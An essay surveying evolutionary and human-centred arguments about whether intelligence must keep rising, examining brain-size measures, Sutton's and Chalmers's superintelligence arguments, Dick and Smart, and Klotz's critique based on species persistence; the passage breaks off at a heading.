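# Why intelligence arises and whether it must keep increasing: human-centred and evolutionary accounts

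## The two accounts, the terms and the timescales

Humans solve a wider range of problems than any other living species and, judging by fossils and stone tools, a wider range than their ancestors of three million years ago. If evolution made humans cleverer than their ancestors, will something cleverer than humans follow, and must it? Biologists, astronomers, philosophers and computer scientists have offered answers, most of which start from one of two kinds of explanation for why intelligence arises.

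A human-centred account explains intelligence by traits unique to humans, such as language, and often treats the human level as the peak of intelligence or as its measure. An evolutionary account explains intelligence by processes that act on all life, above all natural selection. Several of the authors below are exceptions to the expected pattern, in which supporters of evolutionary accounts predict ever more intelligence and supporters of human-centred accounts deny it. Some of the confusion in this dispute arises because people use the word "intelligence" in two senses.

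### Graded intelligence and technological intelligence

Sometimes "intelligence" means flexible problem-solving across many situations. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) combined the features that recur in other people's definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, such as an animal or a program. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus. *The Cosmic Zoo* offers a more biological definition, the ability to integrate experience to anticipate the future, which researchers detect through tool use, complex behaviour in the wild or the learning of unnatural tasks in a laboratory. Under both definitions, intelligence comes in degrees. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a wide spectrum from cockroach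 through mouse to human, with nothing special about the human point on it.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, does not accept a single scale of intelligence. He treats intelligence as a judgement about how a system copes with particular situations, so any ranking depends on the environment. If he is right, a claim that one system is more intelligent than another must always specify the task and the environment.

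At other times "intelligence" means the ability to build technology, a threshold that a species either crosses or does not. This usage comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers listen for radio signals from other civilisations. Frank Drake, who began that search in 1960, devised an equation to estimate how many such civilisations the galaxy holds. One of its terms is the chance that life, once started, will produce beings who can build and operate radio telescopes. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver defends this definition as practical, because humans can use their telescopes to look for other telescopes. Humans are the only species on Earth that meets this standard, and they built their first radio telescopes in the 1930s without any known change in their brains.

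People can switch from one meaning to the other during an argument without anyone noticing. Lineweaver once asked Drake why he expected aliens who had built radio telescopes. Drake answered that the fossil record shows nervous systems growing steadily more complex in all varieties of animals. He answered a question about the threshold with evidence about degrees, so he also has to assume that a lineage which keeps getting better at solving problems will sooner or later build technology. Lineweaver's counterexample is dolphins, which have had large brains for their body size for about 20 million years and have built no telescopes, perhaps because they live under water and have no hands.

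Readers can also make the opposite mistake. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in a passage reprinted in PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?*, wrote that consciousness "at our level of language and conceptual abstraction" has evolved only once on Earth. A reader who drops the qualifier would conclude that intelligence of any kind is a fluke. That does not follow from Gould's point, and *The Cosmic Zoo* contradicts it with evidence that, once nervous systems existed, graded intelligence evolved independently in several major groups of animals, including the group to which octopuses belong. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergent evolution.

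### Where the authors stand

The positions differ on whether intelligence is something evolution tends to produce or arose by accident, and on whether it will level off or keep rising. These two questions sort the positions better than the labels "human-centred" and "evolutionary" do.

Drake is the clearest example of the view that intelligence arises regularly and keeps increasing. He thought that mass extinctions favour animals with better brains, which accelerates the growth of intelligence, and that a planet's life can produce many intelligent species given enough time. In *The future of AI*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton extends this increase to machines, which he sees as the next step in the development of the universe.

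James Miles takes the opposite position in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. He regards human intelligence as a one-in-a-billion event and holds that natural selection cannot increase it further. He also rejects the idea of a spectrum from cockroach to human, because he thinks language took humans across a gap that no amount of ordinary primate intelligence could cross.

Examples of the other two combinations are harder to find. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) comes closest to combining an accidental origin with a continuing rise. It calls humans "clearly strange" among species and human abilities "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", given the brain's narrow limits on cell count, energy and signalling speed. *Plenty of Room Above Us* likewise treats the human level as accidental, since it depends on such things as how large a skull can fit through a primate's birth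 canal. But "strange" does not quite mean accidental, and both works claim only that intelligence could rise above the human level, not that it must.

Miles again comes closest to the view that intelligence arises regularly and then reaches a ceiling. He argues that the need for stable groups limits intelligence in every animal except humans. That ceiling is far below human intelligence, though, so his argument does not cover human-like intelligence. The view could still be applied to human-like intelligence without contradiction, because such intelligence might evolve on many planets and stop increasing on each once the disadvantages of a larger brain outweigh its benefits.

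| | Levels off | Keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| Arose regularly | No clear holder; Miles comes nearest, for non-human animals only | Drake |
| Arose by accident | Miles | No clear holder; *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* comes nearest |

Much of the biological debate concerns only the rows. Gould, Lineweaver and the biologist Ernst Mayr deny that evolution regularly produces human-like intelligence, but this doesn't settle what will happen to intelligence now that it exists.

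Klotz's argument is evolutionary but fits neither column. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and he suggests that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. On this view, the rise in intelligence could end with the extinction of the species, so an evolutionary account need not predict a continuing rise. Miles also reasons from natural selection, but he reaches the human-centred conclusion that the human level is the summit.

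### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that intelligence "has to" increase may have any of these in mind:

1. Evolution tends to produce intelligence (the tendency claim).
2. Intelligence, once it exists, must go on increasing (the necessity claim).
3. Superintelligence is inevitable (the superintelligence claim).

Superintelligence here means a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every cognitive field. The mathematician I. J. Good's 1966 definition, which *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adopts, is stricter and requires a machine to far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that far surpassed every human at everything except writing jokes would fail Good's definition but could still meet the looser one.

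Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence, or no evidence, for the others. Supporting the tendency claim requires cases in which intelligence evolved repeatedly and independently. The existence of humans is not enough on its own, because of what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect: observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rarely it arises elsewhere. Even if the tendency claim is true, intelligence might appear often and then stop increasing.

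The necessity claim requires a force that keeps pushing intelligence upwards and no ceiling to stop it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which models AI systems that improve themselves, describes several kinds of ceiling. One is resources. Even with the best possible algorithms and hardware, a civilisation around one star has only that star's matter and energy, and expanding beyond it is slow. A rapid rise could therefore stop well short of the limits of intelligence. There could also be a limit on the speed of increase, in which case intelligence might rise for ever but still take a very long time to reach a remarkable level.

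The superintelligence claim does not depend on the tendency claim, since a species that arose by a freak accident could still build a superintelligent machine. It also does not need the full necessity claim, because a rise in intelligence that ended somewhere above the human level would be enough. But it does say that superintelligence is inevitable, which is hard to show. An argument that superintelligence is possible, or even likely, is not enough, because a war, a ban or an extinction could still prevent it.

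### Brain size and the encephalization quotient

Fossils preserve skulls and very little behaviour, so attempts to trace intelligence through deep time usually start from the size of brains. Raw size misleads, because large animals tend to have large brains. An elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kg, three to four times as much as a human's, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. The palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison therefore introduced the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. With both masses in grams, his formula is:

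EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Because of the exponent, expected brain mass increases more slowly than body mass, so an animal eight times heavier than another is expected to have a brain only four times heavier. The reasoning, as Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026) explain in *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, is that a body of a given size needs a baseline amount of brain to maintain it, and any brain mass beyond that could serve other cognitive functions.

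For a human weighing 65 kg, or 65,000 g, raising the body mass in grams to the power of two-thirds gives about 1,617, and multiplying that by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 194 g. A real brain of 1,350 g is about 7 times as heavy, so the EQ is about 7. For a chimpanzee of 45 kg, the expected brain mass is 152 g, and a real brain of 390 g gives an EQ of about 2.6. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* collects similar values from earlier work, 7.3 to 7.7 for humans and 2.2 to 2.5 for chimpanzees. EQ compares only brain masses, so an EQ of 7 does not mean that a human is seven times as intelligent as an average mammal.

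EQ has serious weaknesses as a proxy for intelligence. Body mass is in the divisor, so a change in body mass alters the score even when the brain stays the same. A 90 kg human with the same 1,350 g brain has an EQ of 5.6, which is a fifth lower, but nobody thinks gaining weight reduces intelligence that much. Jerison meant the measure for whole species, where individual differences average out, but body mass is still a problem for extinct species because researchers must estimate it from bones. For a single skull of *Homo naledi*, a small-brained extinct human species from South Africa, Cofran and colleagues obtained EQs from 3.7 to 4.5, depending on the estimate of body mass.

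EQ also ranks some animals implausibly. The African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a walrus or a camel. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that EQ ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the opposite order to their cognitive ability.

McBride and Morton (2018) checked this more directly in *Indices of comparative cognition*. They trained sheep to choose between two images, one of which earned food, then switched the reward to the other image and counted how many trials the sheep needed to adjust. They compared the results with published data on other species. The number of neurons in the cortex accounted for 66 per cent of the variation between species, EQ for 42 per cent and braincase volume for 30 per cent. Sheep, whose published EQ is only about 0.6, came third in a table that included primates, dogs and pigs. The exact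 percentages are unreliable because the sample of species was small and the task tests only one kind of flexibility. Still, EQ seems to predict cognition to some extent, though less well than the number of cortical neurons. Among primates, some studies find that absolute brain size predicts test performance better than relative size, though small-brained lemurs do as well as larger-brained monkeys and apes on many tasks.

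Several species outrank humans in total brain mass, mass of the cortex or degree of cortical folding. *The elephant brain in numbers* attributes the popularity of EQ among researchers to its putting humans first by a wide margin. A measure favoured for that reason is poor evidence on whether humans rank highest in intelligence. EQ is more reliable for comparing close relatives with similar bodies.

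### The timescales

The dates below are approximate. The right-hand column gives each period as a share of the whole history of life.

| Event | Years ago | Share of the history of life |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.7 billion | 100% |
| First nervous systems | over 550 million | about 15% |
| Genus *Homo* | 2.8 million | 0.08% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.008% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 0.0003% |
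| Industry | 250 | 0.000007% |

Some of these dates are less certain than others. Klotz puts the origin of life between 3.7 and 4.0 billion years ago. Lineweaver puts the first animals with heads at 600 or 700 million years ago, which would make nervous systems at least that old.

For most of its history, then, life had no nervous systems, and humans appeared only very recently. The later changes also had different causes. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to work on nervous systems and more than two million to enlarge the brains of *Homo*. The 250 years since industry began amount to about ten human generations, too few for selection to have rebuilt the brain, so the growth of human abilities in that time must come mostly from cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone. Computers have existed for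 less than a century. A trend in fossil skulls is therefore weak evidence about the pace of progress in machines, and a few decades of that progress cannot show what evolution tends to do.

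## The argument that evolution leads to superintelligence

Several writers have argued that a process already under way will raise intelligence past the human level, but they disagree about what the process is. Some point to natural selection or to competition between societies, and one compares the universe to a growing embryo. Some of these arguments depend on evolution much more than others, which is easier to see with the premises written out.

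### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, meaning that control of the future will pass from present-day humans to artificial or augmented minds. His argument in that interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, has four steps:

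1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

From these he concludes that AI, or humans augmented with AI, will take over. He says the steps seem "clear and sure to happen", but that the result could be good or bad.

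The lack of a unified human view matters because a single world authority could forbid the research. The step about power extends the forecast from machines to who will be in charge. But Sutton gives no reasons for the third step, which is the superintelligence claim itself. The other three steps give no reason to think superintelligence is inevitable either.

His conclusion is also broad because it counts augmented humans as successors. In a talk covered in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he called it inevitable that people will augment their capabilities through technology. If modest augmentation is enough, succession could happen without any machine surpassing humans. He expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

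The step about politics is less secure than Sutton's wording suggests, because it describes politics as it is now, which can change. In his 2026 talk Sutton urged people to avoid centralised control based on fear, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he proposed "decentralized cooperation" as an alternative to a common purpose. He would have little need to argue against central control if it could never happen.

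Sutton is more careful elsewhere in the interview. His best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), argued that AI methods that rely on computing power and learning have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that this was an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70. The same caution seems to apply to the forecast that researchers will solve intelligence and then keep going.

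After the four steps, Sutton placed AI in a history of the universe with four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. The last two stages differ in understanding, because parents can produce new intelligent beings without knowing how intelligence works, whereas designers who know how it works can change it in other ways and at other speeds. Designed AIs might then design further AIs without biological reproduction.

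He used this history to argue that people should take pride in AI. He first praised AI as a success in the long human effort to understand the mind, then remarked that this view was "human-centric" and that, from the point of view of the universe, AI is a major transition. Whether a human-centred view is a prejudice is a separate question from whether succession will happen.

### From evolved brains to human-level machines

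An older and more modest argument starts from biology. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and he thought the intelligent animals produced by evolution should give engineers similar confidence about AI. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the passage and examines its reasoning.

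The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a formal structure. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts it roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to get the same result much faster. He also considers a stricter wording, on which evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who rejects that version has to hold that evolution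 had supernatural help, used nonmechanical processes or was extraordinarily lucky.

Luck is the most serious of these possibilities. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument contains an unstated step from "evolution did it" to "it was not hard for evolution to do". This step fails because of the observation selection effect mentioned earlier. A further step, from "not hard for evolution" to "not extremely hard for engineers", requires some optimism about engineers, which has to be supported by evidence from outside biology. Shulman and Bostrom add that enough of this optimism makes the evolutionary argument unnecessary, since good enough engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

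Engineers might avoid the difficulty by rerunning evolution on a computer, if they had enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons between them at any one time. Simulating a billion years of that activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10^16, and they judged that even another century of growth at the usual rate would not close the gap. Leaving out processes unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, might reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, but they found no good basis for choosing between these figures. The fact that evolution produced intelligence therefore does not show that engineers will have enough computing power to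 repeat the process.

Chalmers also argues for human-level AI without relying on evolution. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it (simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that the result would be AI.

### From human-level machines to superintelligence

Chalmers then gives the reasons that are missing from Sutton's third step. His standard for superintelligence is demanding. The system must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

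1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Every line carries the qualification "absent defeaters", and "soon afterwards" means within decades.

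The step beyond the human level depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Some methods are extendible, meaning that improving the method yields a more intelligent system. Ordinary reproduction is not, since parents cannot have cleverer children just by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Computer programs and learning algorithms can usually be improved, and Chalmers thinks that human-level AI will either come from an extendible method or help people to find one. A critic could argue that humans are already at a limit of possible intelligence, or at a peak from which no easy path leads higher. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible but does not rule them out.

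For the last step, Chalmers turns to Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines. If intelligence helps in designing machines, a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a better machine than they could, and the process could repeat. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

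Whether machines reach superintelligence depends heavily on this thesis. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence will be more than 100 times its starting level after 49 generations (1.1^49 ≈ 107). If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, a possibility Chalmers raises, the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent. Machines keep improving in both cases but reach superintelligence only in the first. Biology gives little help in deciding between the two, because natural selection enlarged brains without any brain designing its successor.

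The calculation assumes that intelligence has a single scale, an assumption Klotz rejects. Chalmers has a version that avoids it. His version needs only one ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability, and a link between it and other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The link needs its own evidence, and Chalmers thinks it is more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

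### Dick's Intelligence Principle

Even if people can build more intelligent systems, they might choose not to. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick argues that in the long run they will not hold back. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, proposes an Intelligence Principle, according to which the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution. He adds that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He applies the principle to civilisations anywhere in the universe:

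1. The oldest extraterrestrial civilisations, if there are any, could be billions of years old.
2. A technological civilisation can last more than 100 years, and probably far longer.
3. In the long term, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.
4. So, if technological civilisations typically last more than 1,000 years, most intelligence in the universe is probably artificial.

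The Intelligence Principle supports the third premise. Dick argues, on broadly Darwinian lines, that greater intelligence allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete other human species, and that a society that declines to increase its intelligence puts itself at risk from rivals that increase theirs. Biological civilisation would then be a brief phase. If the phase lasts about a thousand years and civilisations survive for about a billion years, only about one in a million would still be biological at any given time.

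The figure depends on uncertain inputs. Nobody has observed another civilisation, so the only evidence about how long one lasts is that humans have had radio for about a century. Dick's 1,000-year threshold comes from extrapolating forecasts about AI, including those of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Dick concedes that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution, and that without one nobody can predict even the near future of human culture.

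The principle also conflates knowledge with intelligence, which Dick's own evidence separates. His everyday examples are education, information and technology, all of which add to knowledge, yet he notes that the brain's capacity has not changed in 100,000 years. The record therefore shows societies pursuing knowledge with the brains they already have, which is far from showing that they would be willing to let machines replace them. Dick accepts that ethical objections might slow the process but expects them to weaken over time. The phrase "to the extent intelligence can be improved" also allows for a limit, so the principle alone does not imply that intelligence rises for ever.

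### Smart's developmental version

The futurist John Smart gives less weight to what societies want. Smart (2009), in *Evo Devo Universe?*, distinguishes two kinds of change. Evolutionary change is unpredictable and creates variety. Developmental change has a direction and tends towards the same predictable result from different starting points. His example is identical twins, whose fingerprints and neural connections differ in detail although they look alike and mature at similar rates. Smart suggests that the universe shows both kinds of change, and that increasing intelligence belongs to the predictable kind. As premises, his view comes to this:

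1. Developing systems pass through their stages in a predictable order.
2. The universe is a developing system, or behaves like one.
3. The stages so far include chemistry, biology and nervous systems, and digital cognition comes next.
4. So intelligence that is no longer biological will arise on Earth and on similar planets.

The sequence of stages comes from Faggella's *John Smart*, a summary of an interview where Smart compares the arrival of human-level AI to that of cells or brains. In a 2021 essay, Smart called postbiological life "an inevitable development" on Earth-like planets, but admitted that little science exists to prove or disprove this belief. He calls his theory speculative philosophy and distinguishes it from the established biology of evolution and development, from which he borrows his terms.

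Smart's best evidence is convergent evolution. Fast swimmers need a streamlined shape wherever there is water, so *Evo Devo Universe?* treats streamlined fins as something physics would impose on any Earth-like planet. Eyes, jointed limbs and tool use are other examples. Smart suggests testing such claims with simulations and with long experiments on fast-evolving organisms such as bacteria. Those tests could show that certain traits recur, but not that the universe follows a timetable in which machines come after brains.

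Biologists know the order of an embryo's stages because they have watched many embryos grow, but nobody has watched another universe develop, and ours has not finished. Embryos also develop reliably because natural selection has shaped their genes over many generations, so a universe that developed reliably for the same reason would need ancestors. Smart (2015) accepts something like this in *Humanity Rising*, where he makes the prediction conditional on the universe growing, reproducing and dying in a cycle. If it does not, he loses his main reason for calling the next stage inevitable.

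### The combined argument

The different versions can repair some of one another's weaknesses. The strongest combination, leaving out the supposed life cycle of the universe, is probably this:

1. Natural selection rewards intelligence.
2. Intelligence has therefore risen over the history of life.
3. Nothing special halts the rise at the human level.
4. Technology continues the process, much faster than biology could.
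5. Competition prevents people from stopping it.
6. So superintelligence will arrive.

The first two premises answer the suspicion that human intelligence was a fluke. The appeal to technology deals with the slowness of biological evolution, and competition is a reason to think that people will use the abilities Chalmers describes. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence:

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
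|---|---|---|
| Selection rewards intelligence | Cleverer animals leave more offspring across many species, even after paying for a larger brain | The costs of a larger brain outweigh its benefits in most environments |
| Intelligence has risen | Brains grow relative to bodies in most fossil lineages, more than random change would produce | A few lineages reach new highs while most stay where they were |
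| Nothing halts it at the human level | Physical limits lie far above the brain, and machines pass human performance without slowing | Very different methods all level off near the human level |
| Technology continues the process | Better AI systems speed up the design of still better ones, and the gains do not shrink | Each improvement costs more effort and achieves less |
| Competition prevents stopping | Rivals keep developing a technology that they would all prefer to halt | Rivals agree to give up a valuable technology and keep to the agreement |

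The combined argument is weakest where it claims that technology continues evolution. Natural selection works through differences in survival and reproduction, whereas engineers choose a goal and work towards it. Technology may well produce more intelligence, but the evidence for that has to come from technology itself rather than from the history of evolution.

At best, competition rules out a deliberate, coordinated halt. It does not prevent the disasters on Chalmers's list of defeaters, and a race between hostile states could make some of them more likely.

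### From possible to inevitable

Moravec's comparison with flight shows the limits of an argument from nature. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not that anyone would build an aeroplane, still less when. Similarly, human brains prove that physical systems can have human-level intelligence, and anyone who thinks such intelligence impossible in principle has to explain them away. But the existence of brains is not enough to conclude that people will build such a system, which also requires premises about skill, money, motives and the absence of catastrophe.

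The existence of human brains also shows only that human-level intelligence is possible. It is not direct evidence that anything can greatly exceed a human brain, just as the existence of birds is not evidence that anything can fly faster than sound. There may be excellent reasons to think that something can greatly exceed a human brain, such as the physical limits on brains mentioned earlier, but these are facts about physics and engineering. Chalmers recognises the difference, so he adds separate premises for the steps beyond the human level.

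The combined argument may make superintelligence likely, but it does not make it inevitable. Chalmers's conclusion allows for defeaters (things that could prevent superintelligence), so it is easier to defend than Sutton's. Sutton's point about the lack of unified control makes one defeater, a worldwide ban, less likely, but war or natural disaster could still prevent superintelligence.

### What biology adds to Sutton's case

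None of Sutton's four steps relies on biological evolution. Two are about research, one is about politics and one is about how power follows intelligence. Humanity would be just as divided, and researchers just as likely to work out how intelligence works and keep going, even if human intelligence were an accident that would never happen again on any planet. A worldwide agreement on AI would also be no harder to reach if palaeontologists found that brains had grown steadily in every animal lineage.

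The cosmic history does not show that superintelligence must follow. Gravity turned dust into stars, chemistry started life, and design comes from deliberate research. These are different causes, and the order of the stages does not show that each had to lead to the next. Many stars, for example, may have no planets with life. Sutton's forecast could be wrong even if his account of every stage is accurate. The history therefore provides context for his conclusion and a reason to welcome it, but is not one of its premises.

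Biology could still support parts of Sutton's argument. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language only "a small veneer" on top. If he is right, working out intelligence may be easier than it looks. Dick cites the spread of humans at the expense of other species, which might also support the claim that the most intelligent beings gain power. But that evidence compares species. Within human societies, power often goes to people with money, allies or armies, and Sutton himself remarked that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons.

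## The charge of anthropocentrism

Sutton called pride in AI "human-centric", which is a mild version of an accusation that both sides make in this dispute. Anthropocentrism means treating human traits, standards or interests as central without an independent reason. The word covers at least four mistakes, and an argument can contain one without the others.

| Alleged mistake | Usual target | Premise it would weaken |
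|---|---|---|
| Choosing intelligence as the measure of evolution because humans excel at it | Believers in a trend | Evolution as a whole is heading towards intelligence |
| Testing other minds by human tasks | Believers in a trend | Animals form a single scale of intelligence with humans at the top |
| Assuming that the human level is a ceiling | People who expect a plateau | Intelligence cannot rise much above the human level |
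| Valuing the future by human interests | Critics of succession | Control by machines would be a bad outcome |

Lineweaver criticises the choice of measures, comparing the human interest in brains to an elephant's interest in noses. Another complaint is that tests based on human tasks hide the abilities of other animals. This complaint may help the people it targets, because if it is right, fairer tests will find intelligence in more branches of the tree of life, which would support the claim that evolution tends to produce it.

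The charge of anthropocentrism is fair against anyone who assumes without argument that nothing could be cleverer than a human. It has less force against Miles, who argues from natural selection that intelligence has a ceiling, so his opponents have to answer that argument.

Whether the future should serve human interests is a question about what is good. The tendency, necessity and superintelligence claims assume nothing about what is good, so the complaint about interests can't support or undermine any of them.

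### Klotz's case against intelligence as the measure

Klotz's August 2026 paper is the fullest recent statement of the complaint about measures. He criticises the belief that general intelligence, the flexible kind that works across many sorts of problem, is extraordinarily valuable. He thinks this belief motivates the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the same flexibility.

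Klotz first concedes that humans have settled every continent, eradicated smallpox and grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion. But those who judge this record are themselves generally intelligent. They count technology, culture and control of the environment as success, then conclude that intelligence leads to success, which Klotz calls circular. A cheetah that could reason about evolution might decide that speed matters most, and a blue whale might choose size.

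He therefore looks for a measure that does not favour thinkers, and proposes persistence, meaning how long a lineage lasts before it dies out. It applies to every organism, and a species that has died out can achieve nothing more. By this measure humans do badly:

| Group | Time on Earth, according to Klotz |
|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria (bacteria that live by photosynthesis) | 2.7 to 3.5 billion years |
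| Nautiloids | about 500 million years |
| Horseshoe crabs | over 450 million years |
| Sharks | over 400 million years |
| Crocodilians | about 250 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years |

Klotz then turns to mass extinctions, which he treats as natural experiments. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76 per cent of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food and to live in burrows or water. Mammals survived, but at the time they were small insect-eaters with modest brains, which grew larger only afterwards. In the worst extinction, 252 million years ago, about 81 per cent of marine species and 70 per cent of land vertebrate species disappeared, and small generalists again did best.

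Klotz calls his last argument the existential risk paradox. *Homo sapiens* took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons, and engineered pandemics are now a further danger. He believes that such dangers follow from the nature of general intelligence, because anything able to change the world fundamentally is also able to wreck it. If so, even an AGI whose goals suited humans perfectly would carry the same danger.

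He wants AGI's developers to show that the risks are manageable, rather than leaving critics to show that they are not, but he does not call for a ban. He adds that if the machines could be conscious, their makers would have duties to them like those of parents to children. On evolution, he concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question and that people should stop treating it as settled.

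### One species against whole lineages

The weakest part of Klotz's case is the comparison in the table above. The human figure is for a single species, while every other figure is for a large group of species that replaced one another over time. The 450 million years for horseshoe crabs, for example, cover several genera.

A fairer comparison is with other mammal species. May (2012), in *Q&A*, reproduces estimates that mammal species last about 1 million years on average and invertebrate species about 11 million. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives an average of about 2.3 million years for North American mammal species since the end of the dinosaurs, based on more than 3,000 fossil species. *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, lasted more than 1.6 million years, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*.

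*Homo sapiens* has existed for 300,000 years so far, so its full lifespan is unknown. Suppose that each mammal species faces the same chance of extinction every year, a simplification that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, consider a good approximation for many groups. About 26 per cent of species will then have died out by the age of 300,000 if the average species lasts 1 million years, and about 12 per cent if the average is 2.3 million. In both cases most mammal species last at least as long as humans have so far, so human survival to date does not show that the species is unusually tough or unusually fragile.

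Every living thing descends from an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the origin of life, so the human lineage is as old as any other. This weakens a reply Klotz could make, that he is interested in lineages and not species. General intelligence, however, is young, and only one lineage has it. Klotz accepts that this is too little to judge by, and writes that even another 100 million years of human survival would only begin to count as evidence of long-term value.

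He also chose his examples after the fact. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that more than 99 per cent of all the species that have ever existed are extinct. Almost all of those lacked general intelligence too. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are survivors from an enormous number of species, and among that many, some would last far longer than average by luck alone. If a million species all had the same yearly chance of extinction, the longest-lived would be expected to last about 14 times as long as the average.

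Klotz concedes that survivorship bias affects his comparison. He defends it by arguing that some unintelligent lineages have lasted an extraordinarily long time, whereas no generally intelligent one has. That is true, but the comparison includes only one generally intelligent lineage, which is too young to have lasted that long.

### Persistence is also a choice

Klotz admits that, instead of persistence, biologists could rank organisms by their geographic range, the number of species in their group, their effect on the environment or their total mass. Plants rank first by mass and bacteria second, while humans make up a negligible fraction. He prefers persistence because it is basic to biology and does not favour clever species over simple ones.

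Even if species survival is a neutral measure, it does not test the claim that intelligence tends to rise. Natural selection favours traits that help individuals leave more offspring, and such a trait can spread even if it makes the species more likely to die out later. Klotz himself distinguishes between what benefits individuals and what helps species last. He cites one study in which birds with larger brains had lower death rates, and another in which larger-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

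Persistence could still matter to a trend, because if large-brained species died out much faster than others, extinction might remove big brains as quickly as selection produced them.

In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) studied the extinctions between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, which hit large mammals hardest. They estimated brain size from the volume of the skull cavity in 50 mammal species that died out and 291 that are still alive. At a given body size, the living species had brains 53 per cent larger on average, after an adjustment for differences between orders (broad groups such as primates and carnivores). The gap shrank to 14 per cent when the researchers took the full family tree into account.

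Body size was still the best predictor of which species died out, and brain size improved the prediction only modestly, but the result goes against the idea that large brains doom a species by slowing its reproduction. Dembitzer and colleagues suggest that flexible behaviour helped animals cope with a changing climate and human hunters. Hunters are an unusual threat, though, and an animal that can learn to avoid people may have no advantage when an asteroid destroys its food supply.

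### Intelligence and mass extinctions

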